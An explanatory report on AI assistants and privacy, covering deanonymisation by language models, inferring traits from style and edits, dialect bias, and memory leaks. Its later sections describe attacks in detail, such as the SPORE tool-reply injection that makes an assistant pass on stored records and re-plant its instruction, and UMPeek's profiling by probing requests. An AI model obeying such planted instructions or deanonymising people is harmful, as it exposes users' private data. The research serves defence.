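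When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 reviewer names that the conference had published, its accuracy in identifying who wrote each review rose from 55 to 76 percent on a subset of 2,000 reviews. It could have scored at most 84 percent, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

Desai and colleagues also asked each model to rate, from 0 to 3, how familiar it was with a person's name. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of none of the reviews by people it rated 0, and of 76 percent of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, it named the user behind 31 percent of comments overall, 2 percent of those by people who had not posted in that forum over the previous year, and 69 percent of those by people with more than 500 posts there. The group of people too little known to identify may be shrinking, though, because letting Fable 5.2 reason for longer raised its accuracy from 8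 to 38 percent for Reddit users it knew only slightly.

Fable 5.2's confidence scores also helped identify which answers were likely to be wrong. On the public texts, its answers were right 87 percent of the time when it assigned them a confidence of at least 25 percent. An attacker with thousands of comments could discard the low-confidence answers and keep a fairly reliable set.

Refusals depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through the coding tool Claude Code, but for only 14 through the programming interface. Differences like this could explain some of the disagreement among people who tried it themselves.

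Somebody like Nora is protected because she has published almost nothing. That protection would last only as long as her emails, and any profile drawn from them, stayed private.

### Topic, time and length

When a model correctly identifies a writer, it may be relying more on the subject than on the prose. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers on language technology. They gave Opus 5.5 either five topic keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named a real author for 12 percent of papers from the keywords and 53 percent from the title and abstract. When they gave it the full text and asked it to name an author, it was right for 76 percent. Style may explain some of the increase from 53 to 76 percent, but a full paper also contains more content.

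The researchers also had a model disguise the style of texts while keeping their meaning. Accuracy in identifying the author then fell from about 41 to 15 percent for a set of private peer reviews by six people. For papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35 to 31 percent. Wording seems to have mattered a good deal in the reviews and very little in the papers.

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) had a model read a paper's title and abstract and narrow five possible authors to a shortlist. When the four wrong candidates came from random fields, the shortlist included the true author 84 percent of the time. When the wrong candidates worked on similar problems, it did so 62 or 52 percent of the time, depending on which database they came from. In the hardest version, the shortlists averaged 2.78 names, and a random selection of that size would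 include the author 56 percent of the time, so the model did no better than chance once topic stopped separating the candidates.

Gloire and Mitra also report that the model's first choice was right for 42 percent of papers, compared with 11 percent for human researchers. The human figure is below the 20 percent expected from guessing, so outperforming the researchers is not much of an achievement.

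Colleagues often write about the same projects, so identifying which of them wrote a message depends more on style. But some details narrow the list of possible authors without any analysis of style. If only six people ever chase the March figures, a complaint about those figures probably came from one of the six.

Style also changes over time, at different rates for different people. An old essay was enough to identify Piper, but old drafts were not enough to identify the other blogger. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into two parts a year apart and matched about a third of the users at 99 percent precision, but they relied largely on lasting interests and circumstances. A style profile built from this year's email might be a poor match for a forum post the same person wrote in 2010. A provider that kept old versions of the profile would have a better chance of matching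 the post.

How easily people can be identified from their writing may change again as assistants write more of it. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, models could name the author of only 1 to 4 percent of the public peer reviews that a detector had flagged as AI-written. But those reviewers had probably not used a tool designed to copy their style. It is not yet known how easily a person can be identified from a draft that an assistant wrote using their style profile.

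Short texts are hard to attribute because a single word can greatly change a measured frequency. Suppose the writer of the staff comment uses "just" seven times per 1,000 words on average. In a 100-word sample, the word will be missing about half the time, and the z-score, calculated from the earlier table, would be −1.5. If it appears once, the frequency is 10 per 1,000 and the z-score is 3.5. Using many features reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14 percent of stories under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000, with about 30 stories in each group. Piper's 125 words were enough because the model had learned her style so well.

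### Searching 10,000 profiles

Suppose a thief has 10,000 style profiles and an anonymous post by one of their owners. A tool with the same error rates as the one in the leaked-memo example (90 percent detection, 1 percent false matches) would produce about 100 false matches on average:

precision = 0.9 / (0.9 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

To reach 90 percent precision with the same detection rate, the tool could wrongly match only about one innocent person in 100,000.

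That calculation assumes the author is in the store. Often the thief won't know, and posts by outsiders add more false matches. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for an attacker who names at most one person per anonymous account:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

An attacker's precision, the share of identifications that are correct, depends on how many accounts have a true match in the pool. Suppose the attacker names the right person for 50 percent of accounts that have a match, names the wrong person for 5 percent of them, and names somebody for 5 percent of accounts that have no match. If every account has a match, precision is 91 percent. If only one in ten does, precision falls to 50 percent, even though those three rates stay the same.

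An attacker can respond by naming fewer people. When Lermen and colleagues assumed that only one Reddit account in 10,000 had a match, their method still found about 9 percent of the true matches at 90 percent precision, because it returned no match in nearly all other cases. This result, too, depends mostly on content, and nobody has shown the same result for style alone.

A list with a hundred false matches can also be useful to a thief who knows something else about the author. If the thief learns that the author works in a department of 40 people, the expected number of false matches drops to 0.39, and precision rises to about 70 percent. If the thief can narrow the group to the six people who chase the March figures, precision would be about 95 percent. Both percentages assume that colleagues are no easier to confuse than strangers, but Claude's habit of mistaking Piper's friends for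 one another suggests that colleagues might be easier to confuse.

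## Inferring sensitive traits from style and edits

Someone who cannot identify the writer of an anonymous post may still be able to guess the writer's age, sex, first language or health. Language models that can read years of a person's posts score above 80 percent for many traits. Most of that success seems to come from what people write about. When researchers limit the influence of subject matter, style still indicates first language fairly well and sex and personality less well, but it reveals little about an adult's age. This matters for style profiles because they may record how a person writes but not what they wrote about.

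### Stated facts, content clues and style

Suppose a staff survey comment reads: "I'm 34, I sat my A-levels in 2010, and whilst I like my team, I dont trust the new rota." The age is a stated fact. The exam year is a content clue to age, because pupils in England usually take A-levels at 18. "Whilst" and the missing apostrophe are style features.

An accuracy figure for attribute inference can reflect all three kinds of evidence. If half the people in a test mention their age, the test partly measures whether a model can find a stated age. To isolate style, researchers can have everyone write about the same topic, compare people within one conversation, or limit a program to features such as the use of "the", "of" and "I".

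In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text* (2009), Argamon, Koppel and colleagues trained separate programs on style features (small grammatical words and parts of speech) and on content words. The texts were blogs by 19,320 people, English essays by students from five countries, and 198 stream-of-consciousness essays by psychology students.

| Trait | Guessing | Style only | Content only | Both |
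|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 50.0% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Age (3 groups) | 42.7% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 77.7% |
| First language (5 groups) | 20.0% | 65.1% | 82.3% | 79.3% |
| Neuroticism (high or low) | 50.0% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

The content figure for first language is probably too high, because the most useful content words included "czech" and "bulgaria", and students in different countries may have received different essay instructions. The style figures also partly reflect content, since people write "I" more often in a diary than in a report. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites work by Mikros and Argiri, who found that many supposedly topic-independent features varied with topic.

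### Why the headline accuracies are so high

For years, most labelled data for this research came from PAN, an annual competition that has included author profiling since 2013. Entrants had to predict one to three of the author's traits, usually gender and age, from texts that were often tweets. They built programs for those particular traits and trained them on labelled examples.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that general-purpose language models could infer personal traits from people's writing without special training. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and tested nine models on eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. The best accuracy was about 85 percent for a model's first guess and 95 percent for its top three. In one example, a user complained about waiting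 to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 correctly placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

That is a content clue, and the test's design favoured such clues. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, then read the comments and labelled the profiles themselves. If someone's age showed only in their sentence structure, a human reader would probably have missed it and left the age unlabelled. The 85 percent figure therefore measures how often a model correctly infers traits that a careful reader can also infer.

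*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that fully automates the profiling of users from their posts. It has four agents. One plans, one collects posts, one extracts personal details and one resolves contradictions. They work through a user's history ten posts at a time. For 250 Reddit users, AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 details per person, including health conditions and family troubles. In an example based on real posts, a user revealed his height by worrying about fitting into a small sports car.

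Du and colleagues did not know these Reddit users' real traits, so they could only check whether human readers agreed with the guesses. To measure accuracy, they used SynthPAI, a collection of comments that language models wrote as invented people. With GPT-5, AutoProfiler correctly inferred age for 84.8 percent of the invented people, education for 83.5 percent and sex for 95.7 percent. Invented people have no lifelong writing habits, so these results provide very little evidence about real people's style.

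In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which posts reveal a person's traits. Their system turns a user's history into a network of linked facts, each connected to the post it came from, so that it can cite the posts behind every guess. They tested it on 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments, after filtering out direct statements of age and sex. It inferred these two traits correctly 84.6 percent of the time. A single prompt based on the method of Staab and colleagues scored 92.1 percent, although it failed on seven users whose histories were too long.

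GraphProfiler typically cited only about 3 percent of a user's posts. When a model saw just those posts, it recovered the trait 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number of random posts. A person's style is present in everything they write, so the model should have done much better on random posts if style had been the main signal. But 7.5 percent is far below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing sex at random, so the model probably often declined to guess. It might have found some signal in the random posts if it had been forced to answer.

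### What style reveals about each trait

Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, studied speech and came closer to holding the topic constant. They gathered transcripts from more than 12,500 podcast speakers and asked language models whether two speakers had the same sex, age group or accent. Some pairs came from the same episode, so the two were probably discussing similar things.

The researchers reported equal error rates, meaning the error rate when a system is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject pairs equally often. Guessing gives 50 percent. For pairs from the same episode, the better of the two main language models had an error rate of 42 percent for sex, 33 percent for accent and 50 percent for age.

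The figure for sex looks worse than it is, because comparing two strangers is harder than judging one. If a model judges each person's sex correctly with probability p, it gets the comparison right when both judgments are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.58, so p = 0.70

That is close to the 72 percent that Argamon and colleagues got from style in blogs, although the calculation assumes that the model judges each speaker separately. On this evidence, style alone gives the wrong sex for more than one person in four. In the blogs, women used more personal pronouns and men used more words like "the" and "of", but these are average differences with much overlap. With content included, the single-prompt method in Khan and colleagues' test correctly identified the sex of 93.8 percent of Reddit users.

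Age is harder to infer. GraphProfiler got 80.8 percent of the Reddit users' ages right, but a range counted as correct if it contained the true age. Style alone did reasonably well on the 2009 blogs, mostly because teenagers stood out by writing "dont" and "im". Phones now insert many of those apostrophes automatically. The strongest style features for bloggers in their twenties and thirties were identical, even though the researchers had left out the ages between the groups. The near-chance result for podcast speakers is consistent with age being hard to infer, but its labels were poor. A program had estimated each speaker's age from their voice, and human listeners agreed with it only 64 percent of the time.

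First language is the trait that shows most clearly in writing style. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained models to sort research abstracts into eight language groups, including American and British English. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Their best model was right 72.8 percent of the time on language-technology papers published up to 2015 and 63.3 percent on papers from 2023 to 2025. Some of this accuracy could come from content, since a Japanese team may well study Japanese. But accuracy fell further when language models rewrote the abstracts, which suggests that wording also helped the models identify the group. The labels were based on authors' names and affiliations, so a few were probably wrong.

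Style can also reveal a writer's region, but the higher scores again come from content. AutoProfiler with GPT-5 correctly inferred the location of 89.7 percent of SynthPAI's invented people. The podcast accent result is better evidence about real language use, but it only separates North Americans from everyone else, and the researchers could not tell which cues the models used.

There is less evidence about education. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) cites earlier research linking education to writing style, but people also mention their degrees and exams, which could explain most of AutoProfiler's 83.5 percent. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) tested how models ranked texts without information about the writers. Claude and Gemini favoured writers who had not finished high school, but this difference disappeared once the researchers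 accounted for topic, length, sentiment and similar features. A narrower difference remained against writers whose education ended with high school.

For personality, style did better than content in the 2009 study. Style separated worriers from calm people 65.7 percent of the time, while close friends average about 69 percent. But the ten most useful content words, including "worry" and "hurt", reached 68.2 percent on their own. The study used only the highest and lowest thirds of the students, and most of an assistant's users will be less extreme.

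When inferring mental health from writing, style is difficult to separate from subject matter, because a depressed person may both write about loneliness and use "I" and "me" more often. *Facebook Language Predicts Depression in Medical Records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) compared the posts of 114 patients diagnosed with depression with those of patients without a diagnosis. Given a random person from each group, the study's program scored the depressed person higher 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The program used both words and topics, so the result does not show what a style profile alone would reveal.

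In *Linguistic Markers Predict Onset of Alzheimer's Disease*, Eyigoz, Mathur and colleagues (2020) controlled for topic by analysing descriptions that healthy older people had written of the same picture. Their program predicted who would get Alzheimer's with 70 percent accuracy in a test group of 80 people, half of whom later developed the disease. The signs included repetition, misspellings and simplified grammar. Email is much less controlled than a picture description, and spelling correction would remove some of these signs, but an assistant might have ten years of one person's writing to compare.

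These style-only results may understate what current models can do. *Better Call Claude* (Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues, 2025) found that recent language models could detect a change of author from one sentence to the next, and may be more sensitive to pure style than earlier research suggested.

### Dialect and prejudice

A model can also treat people differently because of their style without naming a trait. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how models responded to African American English and standard American English. Some texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "he be working late" and "he's usually working late". The prompts did not mention race.

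The models associated African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted speakers of African American English about 69 percent of the time and speakers of standard English about 62 percent. The models described Black people much more positively when the researchers asked about them directly, so a test for open prejudice would not have detected this bias. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so these rates may not apply to current models.

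*Large Language Models Discriminate against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias, which was stronger when the prompt described someone as a dialect speaker than when it only contained dialect. A style profile that says "writes in Bavarian dialect" could therefore do more harm than the emails it summarises, though the researchers did not test stored profiles.

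### Typing and revision

An edit log with precise timing could reveal things that finished text cannot. People type with their own rhythm, which depends on how long they hold each key and how quickly they reach the next. *TypeNet* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2021) used keystroke data from 168,000 people typing set sentences on physical keyboards. With five earlier samples of a person's typing and about 50 new keystrokes, roughly ten words, the system had an equal error rate of 2.2 percent. On touchscreens it was 9.2 percent. By comparison, the best language models in the podcast study had an error rate of about 28 percent when they judged whether 200 words came from a known speaker in a different episode.

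The evidence about emotion is much weaker. For *Identifying Emotional States Using Keystroke Dynamics*, Epp, Lippold and Mandryk (2011) recorded a dozen people's everyday typing and asked them how they felt. Their programs detected states such as nervousness, sadness and tiredness with 77 to 88 percent accuracy, but the sample is too small to show that this would work for people outside the study.

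Typing can also show signs of motor disease. *Computer Keyboard Interaction as an Indicator of Early Parkinson's Disease* (Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues, 2016) compared 42 people with early Parkinson's and 43 without it. A program that measured how long they held down keys gave the person with Parkinson's the higher score in 81 percent of pairs containing one person from each group.

As with the leaked memo, false alarms would far outnumber correct warnings in a large group. If 100 of a company's 10,000 older users have Parkinson's, and a test is right 80 percent of the time both for people with the disease and for people without it, only about 4 percent of its warnings are correct.

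No assistant is publicly known to store the timing of each keystroke. ChatGPT's Computer History feature comes closest. Kaspersky cited a two-hour test in which it recorded about 3,500 events. Someone typing 40 words a minute presses about 200 keys a minute, so those events would cover less than 18 minutes of typing even if every one were a key press. Unless the tester typed very little, the feature probably groups keystrokes together. Its ten-minute summaries can't reveal whether a key was held down a few hundredths of a second too long.

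### When the guess is wrong

Wrong guesses can also do harm. An assistant that wrongly infers that a user is not a native speaker may simplify every draft, and one that mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult may drop the protections it gives to minors. European data-protection law can cover guesses about a person as well as facts.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models for that second mistake. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered an exam question about happiness. The youngest wrote formally and hedged, while the oldest joked about hockey tickets. Lee showed the models the answers and asked them to match each one to an age and gender.

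Random matching would be right a third of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 94 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 63 percent. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 scored between 23 and 35 percent, though their average confidence was between 73 and 88 percent. DeepSeek attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults in 90 percent of trials.

All six models did much worse when they had to estimate the teenager's age without three options to choose from. Gemini did best, with 33 percent, and three models were never within three years of the right age. An assistant that builds a profile usually has no such options either. Context could also mislead the models. When Lee said that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude's accuracy in the matching task fell from 94 to 69 percent.

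The models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust. Three of the six were on average more confident when they were wrong, and only Claude was more confident when it was right, by a slight margin. A provider therefore could not remove the wrong guesses from a profile by deleting the ones with low confidence.

Lee's study is good evidence that a model can mistake formality for a sign of age, but it cannot show how often this happens. It used only three texts, and the formal teenager and joking 45-year-old go against the stereotype. It did not compare the model with human readers, who might have made the same mistake. The signed originals have been lost, so nobody can check the recorded ages against them.

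Demographic traits can also affect who gets blamed for an anonymous text. Wyss and Overdorf (2025) found no measurable demographic bias in *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* when the true author was among the candidates. When they removed the true author, the attribution program tended to choose someone from the same demographic group. For example, if Ewa and Marek are the only Polish speakers in a department, and Ewa writes an anonymous complaint but is not among the candidates, Marek could be wrongly blamed.

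### What Nora's three edits reveal

Nora's edits to the email about the March figures support one modest guess. "Whilst" is more common in British than in American English, so she may have learned British English. Suppose that 30 percent of British employees use the word and 3 percent of everyone else does. In an office where one person in five is British, the chance that a "whilst" writer is British would be:

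(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03) ≈ 0.71

The probability that Nora is British would be about 17 percent in an office where one person in fifty is British. She might instead be Irish, Indian or Australian, or she might be following her employer's style guide.

The other two edits reveal even less about who Nora is. A deleted apology and a polite question do not show her gender, her age, or whether she is confident or anxious. Tom may simply be her boss. Nora changed eight words, while the bloggers in the 2009 study had written 7,250 each on average, and predictions based on their style still gave the wrong gender for 28 percent of them.

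A large edit log could be much more revealing. An email's draft and final version have the same subject, so the differences between them depend less on topic than ordinary writing does. If Nora removed the same kind of phrase from five hundred emails, that would be strong evidence of a habit, though not of the reason for it. There seems to be no published test of how well edit logs reveal age, first language or health.

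Some edits reveal a fact directly, without any inference from style. If an assistant writes "my wife and I" and the user changes it to "my husband and I", the log records that the user has a husband.

### Does AI editing erase these signals?

AI tools now polish so much writing that personal style might stop revealing anything. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts, differences in the complexity of people's writing shrank after ChatGPT's release. Because other things also changed in those years, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite older texts by people. The rewrites kept almost the same meaning but generally varied less in complexity than the originals.

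The researchers then trained programs to predict traits from people's original texts and applied them to the rewritten versions. The scores below are F1 scores. The last column, calculated from these scores, shows how much of the programs' advantage over guessing remained after rewriting.

| Trait | Guessing | Original text | After AI rewriting | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 15% |
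| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 64% |
| Political affiliation | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 58% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 61% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 53% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 48% |

Rewriting removed most of the signal for age and roughly half or less of it for the other traits. The remaining signal may come largely from content, because the programs used all the words in a text and the rewriting kept its meaning. A program trained on rewritten texts might recover more than these did, but newer models may rewrite more thoroughly than the three in the study.

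Rewriting also made the programs more likely to mistake writers for older people, men, Democrats and people with less empathy. Someone who judges a stranger by emails polished with an editing tool may therefore be responding to the tool's changes.

An assistant can infer more than a stranger who reads only the polished text, because it also sees the user's rough drafts, hurried instructions and corrections. Its connected apps may hold years of email from before the user had an AI tool. If Nora has an assistant polish all her messages, Tom may see fewer of her habits, but the assistant still sees them. A feature that writes in her own voice would also restore some of those habits, such as her use of "whilst", to the messages Tom reads.

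## How the contents of a profile leak

An attacker may learn what an assistant has stored about a person without breaking into the provider's systems. In memory extraction, the attacker gets the assistant to reveal the stored records. In behavioral leakage, the records stay hidden, but the assistant's choices or wording reveal what they contain. An attacker who does break in and finds only embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, may still be able to turn them back into text.

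Researchers tested these attacks on general memories, planted numbers and secret words, but none of the experiments described here targeted a style profile. Nearly everything recovered was content, such as health conditions and food preferences, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how well an assistant would protect a record of someone's style.

### Asking for the records

In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stranger could get stored records from AI agents just by sending them requests. The attacker could see what an agent did but could not look inside it. The agents kept a memory of earlier requests. When a new request arrived, the software looked up the most similar old ones and added them to the model's prompt as examples.

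The attack asks the agent for those examples instead of giving it a task, and asks for them in a form the agent can produce. The form matters because some agents, such as shopping agents, can search and click but don't write replies. Without the instruction about form, the attack recovered 6 records from a shopping agent instead of 26.

Each agent's memory held 200 requests, and the researchers made 30 attempts. They recovered 26 requests from the shopping agent and 50 from an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records. The health agent looked up four stored requests per attempt, so 30 attempts could have reached 120. They reached only 55 because similar attempts kept bringing up the same requests. The agent revealed 50 of those 55, so the other requests stayed private mainly because the attack never reached them.

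Both agents kept everyone's requests in one shared memory. Giving each user a separate memory stops this attack, because a stranger who asks for stored records gets only their own. An intruder who has taken over the victim's account can still retrieve the victim's records.

### Getting the records through a connected tool

Separate memories also don't prevent leaks through the tools that an assistant uses. When it books a medical appointment, it may pass the user's health condition from its memory to the booking service. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an attack called SPORE that exploits this. The attacker runs a tool that the victim's assistant can call, and sees only what the assistant sends to that tool. The attack can start only when the victim asks for something that involves the tool.

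SPORE's first reply to the assistant includes an instruction to pass on stored records, and this instruction stays in the conversation. Later replies contain only a topic, and the assistant automatically looks up memories related to it. After each batch, SPORE picks a new topic far from the ones it has covered, to avoid the repetition that limited the earlier attack. Assistants usually limit the number of tool calls per request, so SPORE also leaves an instruction to restart the process later, either in the conversation or in long-term memory.

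The researchers tested SPORE on an assistant that ran on GPT-5-mini and held 200 records, taken from a public collection of patients' questions to doctors:

| How often the victim's requests called the tool | Records recovered |
|---|---|
| 200 times | 80.0% |
| 20 times, with the conversation continuing after each | 47.0% |
| Once, with an instruction left in long-term memory | 76.5% |

In the last case, the user then asked 200 routine questions on a topic that tended to bring back the planted instruction. When the questions had little to do with that topic, SPORE still recovered 42 percent. The best of three older attacks, adapted to work through a tool, recovered 30 percent when the victim's requests triggered 200 tool calls.

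Gao, Chen and colleagues also attacked agents they had set up on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, and recovered between 29.5 and 67.5 percent of the records. They list ChatGPT's memory among the systems that look up records automatically, but they did not attack ChatGPT. If users sign in to the malicious tool, the attacker can also see whose records they are.

A victim might notice that something was wrong, because in the test with 200 calls the assistant answered the user's question properly only 61.5 percent of the time. Software that checked the tool's replies for suspicious instructions cut recovery from 80 to 54 percent, and a warning in the assistant's instructions cut it to 32.5 percent. The researchers also recommend limiting each tool to the kinds of memory it needs, though they did not test this. A weather service, for example, would then never receive health records, whatever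 its replies contained.

### Storing summaries instead of the original text

A provider could also keep less of the original text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random strings in 500 chat histories and tried to get an assistant to repeat them. They recovered 73 percent of the strings with one model and 70 percent with another when the memory held the user's full messages, but 29 and 28 percent when it held only a summary of key facts. With the summary, the assistants were only slightly worse at answering questions that depended on knowing the user.

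That is an average reduction of about 60 percent across several settings, though later work gives the same study's figure as 64 to 76 percent. The test favors summaries because a summary of key facts would leave out a random string. Facts that survive rewording, such as "the user is vegetarian", mostly stayed in the memory. With one of the models, the assistant got 44 percent of such facts right from full messages and 43 percent from summaries.

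A summary of someone's writing style might still include their exact words, because a style profile is meant to record details such as "Signs off with 'ta, M'."

Summaries also make deletion harder. When Chen and colleagues deleted a planted string from the original messages but not from the summary, they could still recover it about 20 percent of the time, roughly as often as if they had deleted nothing. When they also rewrote or removed the summary, they never recovered the string.

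### Working out the profile from the assistant's choices

An assistant can reveal a fact by acting on it, without repeating any stored text. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, built an attack called UMPeek that uses such actions to reconstruct the user model, which is the information about a user that a system uses in a response.

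The attacker in this study is an outsider the assistant deals with on the user's behalf, such as a colleague or a service provider. The attacker has no access to the user's account or the AI provider's systems, and knows nothing about the user beforehand. The attacker may send only ordinary requests, cannot ask what the assistant remembers, and sees only the assistant's replies and visible actions.

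If an attacker asks for a restaurant suggestion without mentioning diet and the assistant proposes vegetarian places, UMPeek records the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian. It repeats the request to check whether the result was due to chance, then changes the task, perhaps by asking the assistant to arrange catering. More vegetarian food supports the hypothesis, while roast beef contradicts it unless the attacker asked for beef. UMPeek reports a claim only if it has enough support and nothing contradicts it.

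The researchers tested UMPeek on four benchmarks, each with three different memory systems. The scores are F1 scores for how well the recovered claims matched what the assistant knew about the user:

| Benchmark | What it contains | UMPeek's score |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 | 5,000 multiple-choice exchanges with 200 invented people | 0.47–0.61 |
| PersonaLens | 5,000 everyday tasks for 79 users | 0.59–0.75 |
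| ETAPP | 4,800 tasks that involve tools | 0.51–0.58 |
| LoCoMo | 1,523 questions about long conversations | 0.80–0.82 |

Across all the tests, UMPeek scored 0.619 and the next-best attack scored 0.100. This lead is partly due to the test rules, because several of the seven rival attacks try to make an assistant print its records or instructions, which was impossible here. A fairer comparison is with a version of UMPeek that asked roughly 15 follow-up questions in a fixed order. It scored 0.281, while the full version, which asked a similar number but chose them based on earlier answers, scored 0.651 on the same cases. The assistant's first reply alone revealed almost nothing.

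Li and colleagues then tried memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. They loaded each with invented chat histories and chose 20 facts that the service had definitely stored. With at most three requests per fact, UMPeek averaged 0.500 and the best rival 0.180, though on Google's service the difference could have been due to chance. They also tested OpenClaw, a complete personal assistant, and in all 25 cases its first reply revealed the preference they were looking for. These tests show that the attack works on real services when they have stored the fact, but they don't measure how often a real user's facts would leak. The defenses the researchers tried reduced recovery but did not stop it.

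UMPeek recovers preferences and constraints, and is designed to ignore surface style. If the assistant writes "whilst" in every reply, UMPeek doesn't count that as evidence. Its scores therefore don't measure how easily an outsider could recover a style profile, although an attacker could probably see the style directly in the replies.

### Hints in ordinary messages

A recipient may learn something private from an assistant's message without trying to. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer routine messages for invented users, such as a request to confirm a hotel booking. Each user's memory contained evidence of one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. Another model then played a curious recipient who saw only the reply and guessed what was private about the sender.

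A reply might ask a travel coordinator for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The coordinator could easily guess that the user has diabetes, even though the reply never mentions it. The researchers counted only cases in which the task did not require the assistant to act on the sensitive memory. They also subtracted the traits that the recipient still guessed when the memory contained no evidence of them.

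The first two columns of figures below come from tests in which the assistant had instructions not to overshare:

| Model | Reply names the trait | Recipient can infer it | Recipient can infer it, without those instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% | 55.7% |
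| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% | 61.3% |

The instructions worked well against plain statements but much less well against hints. The leak rate for a single email would be lower than these figures, because the researchers generated five replies in each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the trait. The recipient also had three guesses per reply, though allowing only one made little difference, lowering the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol from 25.2 to 21.0 percent.

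Removing the name of the condition from the memory hardly helped. A record that listed insulin and glucose monitors, but not diabetes, led to just as many correct guesses. Huang and colleagues suggest giving the assistant only the memories a task requires, or having a second model remove hints from the reply before it goes out. They did not test either idea.

Stored information can also affect a text that has nothing to do with it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) describes an experiment in which models were given a secret word, told not to mention or hint at it, and asked to write a short story. A second model then had to choose which of two stories went with a given word. The word never appeared in any story, but the second model chose correctly up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about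 an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

Stricter orders did not stop the leak. When the researchers told Opus to avoid anything associated with the word, it wrote stories so far from the subject that the second model chose the right one only 25 percent of the time. An attacker who knew about the order could be right 75 percent of the time by picking the other story. The stricter order did make the exact word much harder to name.

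How much leaked depended heavily on the kind of writing. Short jokes revealed nothing, largely because some models told the same stock jokes whatever the word was. Five-paragraph essays revealed the word with only one of the five main models. An email about the March figures involves very few of the free choices that a story does, such as setting, character and event, so most office email is probably closer to the essays than to the stories, though Holtzman and West did not test email.

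### Patterns that readers would not notice

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, looked for traces of protected information too faint for a reader to spot. They gave eight commercial models a random number to protect, then asked for something harmless, such as a list of numbers of the same length. A model told to protect 47 tends to leave it out of the list. One list is weak evidence, so the researchers trained a separate program on thousands of outputs from each model, using secret numbers they had chosen themselves, until it could detect the pattern.

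With Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the program recovered every two-digit number in the test. It recovered 82 percent of four-digit numbers from Opus. For eight-digit numbers, it recovered at most 41 percent of the digits, while guessing would get 10 percent. These are the best scores from many combinations of request and method. Requests for open-ended writing revealed almost nothing. The outputs of two of the eight models revealed nothing useful about numbers of four digits or more.

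Telling Opus more firmly to protect the number made it easier to recover. The program got about 5 percent of digits right after a one-line instruction, no better than guessing, and 64 percent after a long, emphatic one. An instruction such as "never reveal that this user is anxious" might have a similar effect on a profile, but nobody in this study tested that.

A further experiment more closely resembled a stored profile. The researchers put random selections of 15 memories about one invented user into Opus's prompt and gave it routine writing tasks. They trained a program to tell from the output whether a particular memory had been in the prompt. It detected 64 percent of the memories that were present, but also wrongly flagged about 32 percent of those that were absent. A model that only looked for explicit mentions detected 8 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. At the same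 false-alarm rate, the trained program detected 14 percent.

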